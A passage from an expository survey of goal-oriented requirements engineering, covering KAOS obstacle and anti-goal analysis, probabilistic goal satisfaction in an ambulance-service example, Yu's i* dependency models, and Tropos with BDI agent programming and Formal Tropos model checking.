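- **Substitute the goal.** Reverse thrust could depend on whether a sensor detects the plane's weight on the ground, instead of on whether the wheels are turning.
- **Substitute the agent.** If a busy manager never answers a meeting scheduler's emails, the manager's secretary can become responsible for supplying free dates.
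- **Prevent the obstacle.** If people forget meetings, the scheduler can send reminders.
- **Weaken the goal.** "A controller is on duty in every air traffic sector" can become "a controller is on duty, or the next sector has a warning that nobody is".
- **Restore the goal.** If an ambulance gets lost, the service can send another one that is nearer to the incident.
- **Mitigate the consequences.** If water enters a mine faster than the pump can remove it, an alarm can get the miners out. The mine still floods, but nobody drowns.

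The analysis continues after any of these, because the new goals have obstacles of their own. For instance, a weight sensor might not register a very gentle landing.

Weakening a goal is among the options analysts use most often, according to van Lamsweerde, and it is easy to misuse. His example replaces "a mobilized ambulance reaches the scene" with "a mobilized ambulance that has not broken down reaches the scene". A breakdown no longer violates the goal, but the patient is no better off. Van Lamsweerde and Letier therefore require analysts to carry the change through the rest of the graph. In their meeting example, they weaken the goal that informed participants attend so that it covers only people informed some days in advance. A neighbouring goal then has to become stricter to ensure that people get that much notice. If no other goal can compensate, the parent goal has to become weaker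 as well.

Analysts can also change the facts that the model depends on. Ambulance crews sometimes took a different vehicle from the one the system had allocated. They could do this because the order they received at the station included the location of the incident. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggested showing the location only on a terminal inside the allocated ambulance, so that a crew would have to get into the right vehicle to find out where to go.

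### Goals that conflict

Sometimes each goal is achievable separately, but circumstances arise in which nobody can achieve all of them. KAOS calls such goals divergent, and describes the circumstances by a boundary condition B:

{Dom, B, G1, …, Gn} ⊨ false

In words, the goals contradict one another when B holds. The definition also requires that B can happen and that leaving out any one goal removes the contradiction. With only one goal, a boundary condition is an obstacle, so the methods for finding boundary conditions and obstacles are similar.

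Van Lamsweerde takes an example from a requirements document for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. While a train is not under orders to slow down, a safety goal limits its commanded speed to its actual speed plus a margin that depends on the distance to the next obstacle. A comfort goal requires the commanded speed to be more than 7 mph above the actual speed, because a lower command can cause jerky acceleration. If the margin is 10 mph, a train travelling at 30 mph can satisfy both goals with a commanded speed of 39 mph. If the margin shrinks to 5 mph, the commanded speed would have to be at most 35 mph and also more than 37 mph, which is impossible. The goals conflict whenever the margin is 7 mph or less, which is called the boundary condition. When it holds, van Lamsweerde would keep the safety goal and let the comfort goal lapse.

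Boundary conditions can be much harder to guess than this one. Suppose a scientific journal promises that authors will not learn who reviewed their papers and that reviews will reach them unaltered. An analyst can negate the promise of anonymity and work back through the promise of unaltered reviews and a fact about how people recognise each other's writing. This leads to a boundary condition in which the reviewer is the only well-known French expert on the paper's topic and makes typically French mistakes in English. The journal could avoid asking that reviewer, or weaken the promise of unaltered reviews and correct the English.

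### Attackers with goals of their own

In all these cases the failure comes from accident, carelessness or circumstance. In *From System Goals to Intruder Anti-Goals* (2003), van Lamsweerde, Brohez and colleagues turned to failures that an attacker causes on purpose. Van Lamsweerde developed the method further in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (2004). An anti-model is a second goal model whose goals, called anti-goals, are what the attacker wants to achieve.

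The analyst starts by negating a security goal and asks who would benefit. Asking why an attacker would want this leads to higher-level anti-goals, and asking how the attacker could do it leads to lower-level ones. Each branch stops at an action the attacker can carry out or a software weakness the attacker can exploit. The model lists what the attacker can monitor and control, as it does for any other agent, so the analyst can check which anti-goals the attacker can realize.

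Van Lamsweerde analysed the example of an online bank. One security goal is that no unauthorized person knows both an account's number and its PIN. The negation of this goal is that a thief knows both, which would serve the thief's higher goal of stealing money from accounts. The thief can find a matching pair by starting with an account number and trying PINs, or by starting with a PIN and trying account numbers. Banks usually block the search for PINs by allowing only about three attempts per account. This doesn't stop a thief who keeps the PIN fixed and moves from account to account. There are 10,000 four-digit PINs, so if customers' PINs were evenly spread, the thief could expect about one match in every 10,000 accounts, with at most one wrong attempt on each. The bank therefore needs a second security goal of preventing repeated searches for an account that matches a given PIN.

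Security researchers had reported this attack on a real bank in 2000, so the example shows that the method can derive a subtle attack, but not that it would have found this one before they did.

It is less clear how much of this depends on giving the thief a goal. The analyst negates a goal and then works back through domain properties, as with the aircraft's wheels. The attack with a fixed PIN comes from the symmetry between account numbers and PINs, and an analyst could find it without thinking about thieves. Amalio (2009) also derived threats directly from a model of the requirements, in one experiment on confidentiality and another on integrity, without needing prior knowledge of possible attacks.

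Van Lamsweerde gave four reasons why ordinary obstacle analysis was too limited for security. Two were that it left out the attacker's capabilities and the software's vulnerabilities. These concern what an attacker can do, and an analyst could add them to a list of failures without mentioning what anybody wants. The other two reasons depend on the attacker's goals.

One advantage of modelling an attacker's goals is that they guide the search for threats. If a thief wants money, an analyst who has stopped the thief from finding PINs still has to consider every other way to get the money. A plain list of failures doesn't link its entries to a shared goal.

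The other reason is that a goal can completely change an estimate of likelihood. Van Lamsweerde's example is a component of an air traffic control system that helps prevent collisions with the ground. Ordinary obstacle analysis might miss the possibility that several planes crash into adjacent buildings at almost the same time, or rate it as extremely unlikely, which it is as a series of accidents. If the model includes terrorists who want to damage symbols of economic power, the same event becomes a plan that somebody might carry out. This seems to be the most important thing that attributing goals to attackers adds, because attackers, unlike accidents, seek out the weakest part of a system or wait until its defences are down.

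An anti-goal is an attributed goal. No designer assigns it, and nobody expects to find it by inspecting the thief. It also passes the test that Dennett's lectern fails, because it leads analysts to expect events that they would not predict from accident rates alone. But the attribution is crude. Analysts using KAOS assume a worst case that van Lamsweerde calls the "Most Knowledgeable Attacker", who knows everything in their own model, so they don't have to work out what a real thief believes. In KAOS, an agent's "belief" is a statement in its local memory. An analyst who assumes an attacker with the wrong goals may pay for defences against something nobody wants to do and miss an attacker with other aims.

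In 2004 there was little evidence that the method worked. Van Lamsweerde reported only four case studies of anti-models, far fewer than the industrial projects that had used ordinary KAOS. In one of the four, building anti-models revealed weaknesses already known from attacks on an online music shop, where anybody could see confidential order information by guessing order numbers. Every countermeasure may need its own anti-model, and he left open when to stop building them.

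### Goals that hold most of the time

The definition of an obstacle assumes that a goal either holds or fails, but ambulance services work with percentages. London's standard required an ambulance to reach the scene within 14 minutes in at least 95% of cases. A single late ambulance violates the goal "an ambulance always arrives within 14 minutes", but not the standard.

*Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2004) deals with goals that are only partly satisfied. Engineers already compared designs by giving them plus and minus signs, or scores out of ten, for qualities such as speed and safety. Letier and van Lamsweerde thought that such methods generally led to limited conclusions. They proposed attaching measurable quantities, called quality variables, to goals. One example is the time from an emergency call to the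 ambulance's arrival. The target is then a percentage, in this case 95% of calls reached within 14 minutes.

Equations connect the quality variables of a goal to those of its subgoals. For example, the time to arrival is the time it takes to get an ambulance moving plus the time it takes to drive. If ambulances always set off exactly 3 minutes after the call, the service meets the 14-minute limit whenever the drive takes 11 minutes or less. If better software cuts the 3 minutes to 2, drives of up to 12 minutes also meet the limit. How much the software improves the percentage therefore depends on how many drives in London take between 11 and 12 minutes, which a plus sign next to "speed" does not show.

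Antoine Cailliau and van Lamsweerde added probabilities to obstacle analysis in 2012. In their framework, as van Lamsweerde summarises it, the probability of a goal is the share of relevant cases in which it holds. For the ambulance goal, the relevant cases are those in which somebody reports an incident. If periods without incidents counted as successes, a service could improve its score without sending any ambulances. Each goal has a required probability and an estimated one, and the difference between them measures how serious the shortfall is.

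The estimates start from the most specific obstacles, for which there may be records or expert opinion, and the analysts combine them upwards. Suppose a goal has three independent obstacles, with probabilities of 2%, 3% and 1%, and that any one of them is enough to defeat it. The goal holds only if none of them occurs, so the probability that it fails is

1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.059

or about 5.9%. Simply adding the three figures would give 6%, which counts the rare cases with more than one obstacle more than once.

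Van Lamsweerde's ambulance example uses the same formula with more detail. He assumes that an ambulance is in an unfamiliar area in 20% of cases, that its satellite navigation is broken in 10%, and that the crew gets lost in 95% of the cases where both are true. Crews therefore get lost in 1.9% of cases (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95). He also assumes traffic jams in 2% of cases and breakdowns in 0.5%. Nearly all of these problems make the ambulance late, so a mobilized ambulance arrives late about 4.3% of the time. With similar estimates for the rest of the model, the service as a whole reaches the scene in time in 92.8% of cases, 2.2 percentage points short of the standard.

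The model also helps engineers decide what to fix first. If the other estimates stay the same, any one of the three obstacles (getting lost, traffic jams or breakdowns) would not take the service below 95%, but any two together would. The figures are illustrative, not measurements of the London service. The framework needs only a rate for each obstacle, not an explanation of why the failures occur, so it can treat roads, nurses, navigation units and, in principle, learned components alike.

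### When failures come together

The calculation assumes that the three obstacles are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not make another more or less likely. A snowstorm breaks this assumption, because it causes traffic jams and breakdowns on the same day. The error is limited here, because the goal would fail in 3% of cases if the obstacles overlapped as much as their rates allow, and in 6% if they never overlapped. The estimate of 5.9% might therefore be too high, but it can be at most 0.1 percentage points too low.

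Backups are different because they fail only when several things go wrong at once. In van Lamsweerde's model, an ambulance station can receive its orders by fax, which works in 90% of cases, or by phone, which works in 95%. If the two fail independently, both fail in 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of cases. But if the phone fails mainly because nobody is at the station to answer it, nobody will be there to read the fax either, and both could fail in as many as 5% of cases, ten times the estimate. In that case the fax would add nothing to the phone, although in the model it prevents nine out of ten failures.

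Van Lamsweerde suggests replacing two dependent obstacles with three independent ones: the first alone, the second alone, and both together. Strictly, these three are mutually exclusive rather than independent, so an analyst should add their probabilities instead of using the formula above. In practice, the probability of both together is hard to estimate, because a service may have many records of failed faxes and unanswered calls but few of nights when both happened.

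Past records help even less if someone causes the failures deliberately. An attacker who wants a station to miss its orders has reason to cut off both the phone and the fax, even if they have rarely failed together. In 2004 van Lamsweerde listed the likelihood of anti-goals among the problems he had not yet solved.

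## i*: goals attributed to actors from outside (1995–2011)

In an anti-model the attacker has goals, but the nurses, ambulance crews and programs elsewhere in the KAOS model have only duties. Eric Yu, a computer scientist in Toronto, had removed this difference several years earlier with his method, i*. An analyst using i* attributes separate goals to every actor, which may be a patient, an insurance company or a computer, without a master list that they all serve. The name refers to "distributed intentionality", according to the University of Toronto's page about the method.

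### Why Yu gave each actor its own goals

The method dates from Yu's 1995 doctoral thesis, *Modelling Strategic Relationships for Process Reengineering*, which looks at how health insurance works. An ordinary diagram of the process shows patients paying premiums, doctors sending treatment plans to the insurer, and the insurer paying the doctors. It does not show that doctors send the plans before treating patients because the insurer might otherwise refuse to pay, or that the insurer asks for the plans to avoid paying for unnecessary treatment. Someone who redesigned the process without knowing these reasons could remove the step because it looked like pure delay, and the insurer might then stop trusting the claims.

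KAOS analysts also ask why each duty exists, and answer by linking it to a higher goal. Yu objected that these higher goals belong to the system as a whole. He wrote that designers using such methods start from scratch with global goals and end with tightly constrained relationships between agents. But a patient, a hospital and an insurer have no common designer and may want incompatible things.

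Yu put the objection more sharply in *Agent Orientation as a Modelling Paradigm* (2001). He argued that KAOS analysts have already reduced goals to operations by the time they assign them, so the agents in a KAOS model do not deal with one another as parties with goals. His description is slightly inaccurate, because analysts assign the lowest-level goals and derive the operations from them. But he was right that a KAOS agent has no reason of its own to pursue the goals it is assigned. KAOS analysts can also detect conflicts between goals, as with the speed limits on the BART trains, but they assume that somebody has the authority to decide which goal gives way. Somebody at a railway does, but a group of competing hospitals, laboratories and pharmacies may have nobody with that authority.

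### Who depends on whom

Yu built a small model of telemedicine in *Agent-Oriented Modelling*, another article from 2001. Equipment takes a patient's vital signs at home, and a host computer oversees several such patients for a healthcare provider. The first of the two i* diagrams, the Strategic Dependency model, shows the actors and what each relies on the others for. Yu calls the actor that relies on another the depender, and the actor it relies on the dependee. The four types of dependency differ in how much they leave the dependee to decide.

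| Type | Example | Who decides what |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The patient relies on the provider to treat her sickness | The provider chooses the treatment |
| Task | The provider relies on the patient to follow a treatment plan | The provider has chosen the steps, and the patient has freedom only within them |
| Resource | The provider relies on the patient for her vital signs | Nobody expects to have anything to decide |
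| Softgoal | The patient relies on the provider for a flexible treatment plan | The provider suggests options, and the patient judges whether they are flexible enough |

The instructions in a task dependency are constraints and need not be complete. A doctor may tell a patient to take a medicine four times a day, two hours after meals, without explaining how to remember to take it at work. In a softgoal dependency, the dependee proposes options and the depender accepts or rejects them, and through this the two sides find out what counts as success.

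Dependency types differ in who has to solve the problem when something goes wrong, so an observer often cannot tell them apart by watching what passes between the actors. In an example from Yu's thesis, a car owner takes a stalling car to a repair shop. If the owner says "just get it fixed", the dependency is a goal. If the owner wants it fixed economically, the dependency is a softgoal: the shop might offer to overhaul the carburettor or, as a stopgap, raise the engine's idle setting, and the owner picks one. If the owner asks the shop to raise the idle setting, the dependency is a task, and the shop has no chance to suggest anything better. If the two sides can only deal with a fault by replacing the car, the car is a resource. In all four cases, a car goes into the shop and a working car comes out.

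Some exchanges involve no dependency. In Yu's example, a cashier receives information about a customer's credit. If the cashier would be no worse off without it, the information is only a flow, and the analyst should not draw a dependency.

Computers can be on either side of a dependency. Yu modelled a program that arranges meetings. The person calling the meeting relies on the program to find a date, which is a goal dependency because this person does not care how the program does it. The program relies on the same person to enter a range of dates by a fixed procedure, which is a task dependency. The program therefore has more freedom than its user in this part of the model. The person calling the meeting still relies directly on important participants to promise to attend, because this person, not the program, has a stake in their coming.

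### Inside an actor

The Strategic Dependency model leaves out the actors' reasons. A second diagram, the Strategic Rationale model, shows these reasons as a graph of goals, tasks, resources and softgoals inside each actor. A means-ends link connects a goal to a way of achieving it, and a goal with several such links can be achieved in several ways. Decomposition links break a task into the parts it needs. Contribution links show how an option affects a softgoal. "Make" means the option is enough to satisfy the softgoal, and "Help" means it has a positive effect but is not enough on its own. "Break" and "Hurt" are their negative counterparts, and "Unknown" means the effect is not yet known.

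In the telemedicine model, the patient wants to be well, and Yu gave her two ways to achieve this. In provider-centred care, each provider creates and keeps its own records about her. This was the practice at the time and led to partial records, delays and repeated laboratory tests. In patient-centred care, she controls her full medical history, and a software agent acting for her gives providers access when they have a legitimate use for it. The patient also has three softgoals: privacy, a normal lifestyle and good quality of care. Patient-centred care contributes positively to the first two, but its contribution to quality of care is labelled Unknown.

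To compare the options, the analyst gives each element a label, such as satisfied, partially satisfied, conflicting, unknown, partially denied or denied, and traces how the labels spread along the links. In the usual scheme, a satisfied option passes full satisfaction along a Make link, partial satisfaction along a Help link, partial denial along a Hurt link and full denial along a Break link. A task takes the worst label among its necessary parts, since it needs all of them, while a goal takes the best label among its alternative means, since it needs only one.

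Suppose the patient chooses patient-centred care and both positive contributions are Help links. Privacy and a normal lifestyle become partially satisfied, while quality of care stays unknown. In such cases, Yu advised refining the softgoal. An analyst might divide quality of care into complete records and fast access in an emergency. Keeping all the records together helps completeness, but needing the software agent's permission could hurt fast access. If both of these softgoals help quality of care, then quality of care receives one partly positive label and one partly negative one, which makes it "conflicting". The patient now has to say whether complete records or fast access matters more to her. She could also let emergency doctors see the records without permission, which would remove the delay but add a Hurt link to privacy.

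Labels also spread from one actor to another through dependencies. If the monitoring equipment breaks down, the provider no longer gets the vital signs, and the provider's monitoring task is labelled "denied". If the provider can send a nurse instead, the goal of treating the patient may still be satisfied. If not, the denial spreads to that goal and then to the patient's own goal of being well. Yu later wrote that this analysis was meant to find out "which and whose goals" each design would meet.

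In his thesis, Yu assumed that a suitable scheme for spreading labels existed, such as the one Lawrence Chung had developed for quality requirements, and did not work out the rules himself. Most of his diagrams have only plus and minus signs. Later researchers automated the procedure, and some of their tools prompt the modeller when labels clash. The labels show order but not quantity, so they have the same limits as the signs and scores that Letier and van Lamsweerde criticised.

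Label propagation was one of several ways to analyse these graphs. In *Analyzing Goal Models*, Horkoff and Yu also listed metrics, planning algorithms, simulation and checks of formal properties, and they thought the variety discouraged practitioners from using any of them. The notation also varied, and there were two attempts to standardise it. In November 2008 the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, approved a standard that includes the Goal-oriented Requirements Language (GRL), which is based on i*. In 2016 Fabiano Dalpiaz, Xavier Franch and Jennifer Horkoff published iStar 2.0, a smaller core language meant to give the many dialects of i* a common basis.

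### Whether a dependency is safe

An actor that relies on another can achieve things it could not achieve alone, but it is worse off if the other fails. Yu distinguished three strengths of dependency by how bad the failure would be. The depender loses only part of a plan if an open dependency fails, a whole plan if a committed one fails, and every plan it knows of for that purpose if a critical one fails. A patient with only one provider within reach depends on it critically for treatment, so she also has reason to care about whom the provider depends on, such as the laboratory, and whom the laboratory depends on.

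The thesis also gives a formula for when an actor can count on somebody else. Let A(y, g) mean that actor y has a way of achieving g, and C(y, x, g) that y is committed to achieving g for actor x. Let W(x, g) mean that g is "workable" for x, which is to say that x judges that it would work out. Then

A(y, g) ∧ C(y, x, g) → W(x, g)

where the arrow means "if … then". Yu adapted these ideas from research on artificial agents, where ability and commitment together implied that the agent would actually achieve g. A designer can build a robot to obey such a rule. Yu was describing people and organisations that already existed and might not obey it, so he weakened the rule in two ways. The conclusion is only that x expects success, and the formula as a whole is something that x believes and may have to justify.

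An analyst can look for three kinds of justification. A dependency is enforceable if the depender can make the dependee suffer for failing, usually because the dependee relies on the depender for something else. Assurance is evidence beyond the dependee's own word that it will deliver, such as the fact that delivering is in its interest. Insurance is a way to limit the damage from a failure, such as a second source.

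*Understanding "Why" in Software Process Modelling, Analysis, and Design* (Yu and Mylopoulos, 1994) applied these ideas to a software project, using an early version of the dependency model. The programmers and testers rely on the project manager for things like career advancement, so the manager can enforce their commitments to him. The customer has no such hold over the project manager but pays the general manager, whose recognition the project manager wants, and so can put pressure on the project manager indirectly. Each extra step makes that pressure less certain. The software's users pay nobody, and no chain of dependencies leads from the project manager back to them, so they cannot enforce their wish for a user-friendly system.

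Assurance can also be negative. The same project manager wants designers not to add features the customer never asked for, but the designers are specialists who like state-of-the-art designs. The manager should expect trouble even if the designers have promised to keep things simple.

The health insurance example in Yu's thesis shows how changing the arrangement can make the same dependency safer. Doctors want insurers to process claims quickly. In the first arrangement, doctors treat patients and then claim their fees. The claims managers don't rely on the doctors for anything, so the doctors cannot enforce prompt payment, and the insurer gains from delay because it keeps the money longer. In the second, the insurer has to approve each treatment in advance. Delay now costs the insurer money, because patients can get sicker while they wait and need more expensive treatment. Doctors still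 cannot punish a slow claims manager, but they have some assurance because the insurer also wants a quick decision. The drawback is that claims managers cannot judge whether a treatment is worthwhile, so they have to pass each plan to a medical assessor, which takes time.

In a third arrangement, the doctor receives a fixed fee for each member of a health plan and pays for laboratory tests. Patients no longer wait for approval, and the doctor has a reason to avoid wasteful tests. The doctor also has a reason to skip useful ones, so an analyst would want to know what protects the patient. Yu said these models were much simplified and not meant to describe American health care accurately.

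Insurance differs from the other two because the depender can arrange it without the dependee. A doctor can send samples to two independent laboratories, and a patient can get a second opinion. As with the fax and the phone at the ambulance station, the second source helps only to the extent that it does not fail together with the first.

Yu formally defined the strengths of dependency, but not enforceability, assurance or insurance. He thought that whether a safeguard is sufficient depends on the judgement of the actor who takes the risk. Two analysts can therefore agree on every link in a diagram and still disagree about whether the patient should rely on the provider.

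### Roles, positions and agents

"Actor" is the general term in i*, and "agent" has a narrower meaning than in KAOS. An agent is a concrete actor, such as a particular person, machine or program. A role is an abstract actor, defined by what others expect of whoever plays it. A position is a set of roles that one agent typically holds together.

Analysts use these distinctions to record whether a dependency belongs to a role, a position or an agent. In the project Yu and Mylopoulos describe, whoever monitors progress relies on the team for reports, so that dependency belongs to the role. John, the project manager, also wants recognition from his boss. That wish belongs to John, not to his position, since he hopes to be promoted out of it. The taste for state-of-the-art design likewise belongs to the specialists who work as design engineers. Their position requires them to stick to what the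 customer wants, so the conflict is between an agent and the position it occupies.

Yu and Mylopoulos observed that enforcement often works through agents because they, "especially human agents", are the ones who can suffer. This matters when a machine takes over a role. Suppose a program replaces the nurse who watches a hospital's monitors at night. The role stays the same, and the hospital still relies on whoever fills it to notice danger. But the nurse also wanted to keep her job and took pride in her work, which gave the hospital some enforcement and some assurance. The program supplies neither, so the hospital needs other grounds for relying on it, such as test results or a person who also checks the monitors.

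### Agents in the world and agents as software

By 2001 many programmers were also using the word "agent", for programs that act on their own initiative and cooperate with one another. In *Agent-Oriented Modelling*, Yu argued that programmers needed the shared vocabulary for building software ("agents-as-software"), while requirements analysts needed it for describing people, organisations and machines that mostly lay outside their control ("agents-in-the-world").

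Autonomy in software is the ability to act without direct intervention from people or other programs. Programmers have to create it deliberately, and more of it makes a program more powerful but harder to build. Agents in the world are already autonomous, which earlier modelling methods had ignored for simplicity. An analyst who adds autonomy to a model of a hospital is only admitting to knowing less about what the hospital will do, not making it more capable. Yu wrote that in i* the analyst "should not rule out any behaviour". An actor's dependencies and interests give hints about what it will do, but no guarantees. Yu therefore advised planning for failure, for instance with a backup for the patient monitoring system.

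Intentionality, or having goals and beliefs, similarly means something different for a software agent than for an agent in the world. A software agent's goals and beliefs may be data structures that the program uses to generate its behaviour. An analyst ascribes goals to an agent in the world to describe it and to compare possible arrangements without listing every step it will take, and assumes nothing about its internal mechanism. Yu pointed out that an entity modelled as an agent may end up being built as ordinary software with no explicit goals. The test for attributing goals is whether the modeller finds the description useful, which is close to the view of Dennett and Newell. Yu kept this notion of an actor when he later proposed extending i* to AI systems.

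Programmers have to build rationality into a software agent, to make it select actions according to its stored goals and beliefs. For agents in the world, the modeller assumes rationality. The modeller supposes that each actor picks the option that best serves its interests, which may be altruistic, and infers what it would probably do. Yu called this assumption "a convenient idealization". The conclusions are limited by the modeller's incomplete knowledge of the actor and by the actor's own limited reasoning.

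A goal in i* is therefore an attributed goal, while the goals inside a software agent are implemented. Software in an i* diagram can have an attributed goal without an implemented one, as did the chess program that brought its queen out early.

### What could show an attributed goal to be wrong

If the analyst doesn't rule out any behaviour, it is hard to see how an actor's behaviour could show that the goal attributed to it is wrong. Suppose the analyst attributes to a provider the goal of treating patients, and the provider ignores an alarm. The analyst can say that the provider is autonomous and leave the model unchanged.

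Yu had two replies to this kind of worry. One is that a goal separates the possible courses of action that lead to it from those that do not. This distinction is enough to classify what the provider did as a failure, but it gives no reason to have expected the provider to act differently. An assigned goal would support the same classification.

His other, better reply is that an actor could in principle behave in arbitrary ways, but it lives among other actors who expect things of it, and it will suffer if it lets them down. Its behaviour is therefore "largely predictable, although not in a precise or minute way". On this reading, "ruling out no behaviour" means only that no behaviour is impossible, though some is much less likely. A provider that ignores one alarm may still have the goal the model attributes to it, but a provider that ignores most of them probably does not. But i* has no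 probabilities, so the modeller never has to say how many ignored alarms would be too many.

The reply gives attributed goals most of their predictive value, but it applies much less to software than to the people and organisations in the same diagram. A hospital that neglects its patients loses business, and a doctor can lose a licence. The meeting program has no customers or career of its own to lose. If its behaviour is predictable, that is because of how somebody built it, which i* deliberately leaves out.

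Analysts can check an attributed goal in several ways. Yu proposed querying the model and seeing whether the results match what people intuitively expect. This is worth doing with human actors, because a doctor can tell the analyst why she submits treatment plans. But this method tests the model against people's beliefs about the process, and an insurer's staff may sincerely describe a goal that has little effect on what they do.

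A stricter check is to look at what happens when something fails. If a supposed resource stops arriving and the actor carries on as before, the actor did not depend on it. If the patient's plan stops working and the provider still insists that she follow it, she has a task rather than a goal.

The analyst can also check attributed goals against the actor's choices. An insurer that wants quick approvals should take an easy opportunity to speed them up. If it repeatedly declines, that casts doubt on the attribution. The analyst could keep the attribution by adding another softgoal, such as discouraging claims, that outweighs the first. The addition might be correct, but an analyst who may add softgoals after every surprise can explain any choice. The check is therefore useful only if the analyst writes down the goals and their priorities before seeing the choice.

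Unlike a KAOS model, an i* model cannot support a proof of its top-level goal or let an analyst show from a single run that an agent has breached its duty. Yu accepted that goal descriptions may not be detailed enough to build a system from, and that analysts need them earlier, when they are choosing between arrangements. At that stage, an analyst using i* can ask what the nurse gains by responding to an alarm and what the hospital will do if she does not, whereas a KAOS model records only an expectation that she will respond.

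These checks require observable behaviour, but analysts often draw i* models of systems that do not exist yet. While the meeting program is still a proposal, its goal of finding a date cannot describe anything it does. The goal records what the person calling the meeting would expect of the program, and that expectation becomes the program's assigned goal once programmers agree to build it. If the finished program then fails to find a date, its users will report a fault in the program rather than conclude that the analyst was mistaken about its goal.

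## Tropos: goals carried into the running program (2001–2013)

In i*, a program can have a goal on the diagram that appears nowhere in its code. Researchers in Trento and Toronto tried to fix this with Tropos, a method that starts from i* diagrams and continues to a working program. In *Towards an Agent Oriented approach to Software Engineering* (2001), Perini, Bresciani and colleagues proposed that engineers use the notions of agent, goal and plan in every phase from the first analysis to the finished code.

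Earlier methods had developed in the opposite direction, with structured programming coming before structured analysis and object-oriented programming before object-oriented analysis. Analysts therefore described organisations in terms invented for code. In *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, a lecture on the method he had helped to develop, Mylopoulos (2019) asked what would happen if programmers took their concepts from requirements analysis instead. He thought that the usual methods turned goals into fixed procedures too early. His example is a program that tells people about meetings. In one design, the controller gives the interface a finished sentence to display, asking the user to see Smith at 9 the next morning. In the other, it gives the interface the goal of communicating that meeting. The second design is easier to adapt to users who speak another language or cannot read a screen,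 because the interface can still select how to convey the information.

### From a citizen's wish to a plan in the code

In *Tropos* (2004), Bresciani, Perini and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simplified version of a real project, a website where the government of Trentino, in northern Italy, would offer information from museums and other cultural organisations. They divided the work into five phases.

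In the first phase, early requirements, the analysts draw a diagram of the people and organisations involved. A citizen's goal is to get cultural information, which she can do by visiting museums or using cultural websites. To use the planned website, she depends on the provincial government for both the site and internet access. Bresciani and colleagues stress that the citizens, not the design team, decide which goals the diagram gives them, so the citizen's goal is an attributed goal.

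In the second phase, late requirements, the analysts add the planned system to the diagram as another actor, and the government delegates to it the goal of providing cultural services. They split this goal into making reservations, providing information, offering educational services and offering virtual visits. Providing information includes searching for it, and they list four plans for searching: by subject, place, keyword and period. The system does not exist yet, so these are goals assigned to it.

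In the next phase, architectural design, the designers divide the system into smaller actors and pass the subgoals to them. In a search by subject, for example, one actor classifies the subject the user asked about, another searches the museums' sources, and a third combines the results. The designers then give each actor a capability for each of its dependencies. The classifier depends on a form in which the user specifies a subject, so it needs the capability to obtain that form. Finally, they group the capabilities into software agents, and different designers may group them differently.

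During detailed design, designers draw each capability as a flow chart of events and plans. When search results arrive, for instance, the agent that runs the user interface compares them with patterns stored among its beliefs and saves a set of results, which may be empty. In the last phase, programmers implement the design in JACK, a Java-based system for programming agents. JACK has constructs for agents, capabilities, beliefs, events and plans, so most parts of the design have a direct counterpart in the code.

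The citizen's goal is harder to find in the code that Bresciani and colleagues printed for the user-interface agent, which declares capabilities, events, stores of beliefs and plans, but no goals. The arrival of results triggers the plan for evaluating them, and nothing in that plan refers to anyone who wants cultural information. JACK allows agents to have explicit goals, but in this part of the example the citizen's goal appears only in the design documents, as the reason for writing the plan.

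### How the program selects and drops plans

JACK is one of several systems for writing belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs. A BDI program keeps records of its beliefs, which are data about its surroundings; its desires or goals, which are the conditions it has to bring about; and its intentions, which are the plans it has started to carry out. Programmers write a library of plans in advance and specify which events can trigger each plan and when it is suitable.

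The basic cycle is similar across platforms. When the program acquires a goal or receives a message, it looks up the plans that respond to that kind of event. It discards those that don't fit its beliefs about the situation, selects one of the rest by a rule the programmers set, and adds it to its intentions. It then carries out its intentions step by step while continuing to respond to new events.

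Suppose a visitor to the Trentino site wants to read about medieval castles, and the site's program has an explicit goal of finding that information. It selects the plan for searching by subject, but the museum's database does not recognise the subject. The program drops that plan and keeps the goal, so it can try a keyword search. It drops the goal once it has found the information or has no suitable plans left, or if the visitor cancels the search.

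Bresciani and colleagues acknowledged that Tropos was not yet suitable for agents that needed advanced reasoning about plans and goals. Morandini's *Goal-Oriented Development of Self-Adaptive Systems* (2011) extended it so that goals remain explicit objects in the running program. Designers specify when each goal counts as achieved, what might go wrong and how the program should recover, and a tool generates code for Jadex, a BDI platform. Morandini also distinguished goals to achieve from goals to maintain, which affects when a program can drop them. A cleaning robot, one of his examples, can drop the goal of cleaning a room once the room is clean. If it also has the goal of keeping its battery charged, it has to keep that goal even when the battery is full, because the battery will run down again.

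A goal of this kind is an implemented goal. If someone changed the stored battery level at which the robot must recharge, the robot would return to its charger at a different time. The word "goal" has therefore changed meaning twice between the first interview and the code. The developers of Tropos regarded using the same vocabulary throughout as an advantage, because it narrows the gap between descriptions of users and descriptions of software, but it can also hide a mismatch. The website could store the goal of finding information about castles and pursue it perfectly, even if most citizens only wanted to know whether a castle was open.

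Mylopoulos also pointed out that engineers can only partly describe people and organisations, and cannot prescribe what they do, whereas programmers have to prescribe a software agent completely when they implement it. Yu had drawn a similar contrast in 2001 between agents in the world and agents as software. The goal of finding out about castles leaves open which of the four searches to use. An analyst modelling a citizen can leave that open, just as Newell left open which door the princess would choose, but a program needs a rule for choosing, even if the rule is to pick at random.

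### Formal Tropos and the absent student

A Tropos diagram can show that a teacher depends on students for exam answers, but not when that dependency begins or ends. Fuxman, Liu and colleagues added this information in *Specifying and Analyzing Early Requirements in Tropos* (2004), using a language called Formal Tropos, which borrows its temporal logic largely from KAOS. A creation condition must hold when an actor begins to want a goal, and a fulfilment condition must hold when the actor achieves it. By default, a subgoal can arise only while its parent goal is unfulfilled. For example, a student who already has a passing mark has no reason to start depending on the teacher for another one.

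Engineers can then test the model with a model checker, a program that searches the possible histories of a finite model for one that violates a given property. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample. Fuxman and colleagues used the model checker NuSMV to check assertions, which should hold in every history, and possibilities, which should hold in at least one. Checking possibilities can reveal that a model is too strict, for instance that no student could ever pass the course.

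In their model of a university exam, the teacher gives an exam only if some student wants to pass it. They expected this condition to guarantee that the teacher would never wait for an answer from a student who had no intention of passing. In slightly simplified notation, the property is

∀a ◊∃p (p.exam = a.exam ∧ p.student = a.student)

Here a stands for an answer that the teacher expects, and p for a student's goal of passing an exam. The formula means that for every expected answer, there is now or will be such a goal for the same exam and student.

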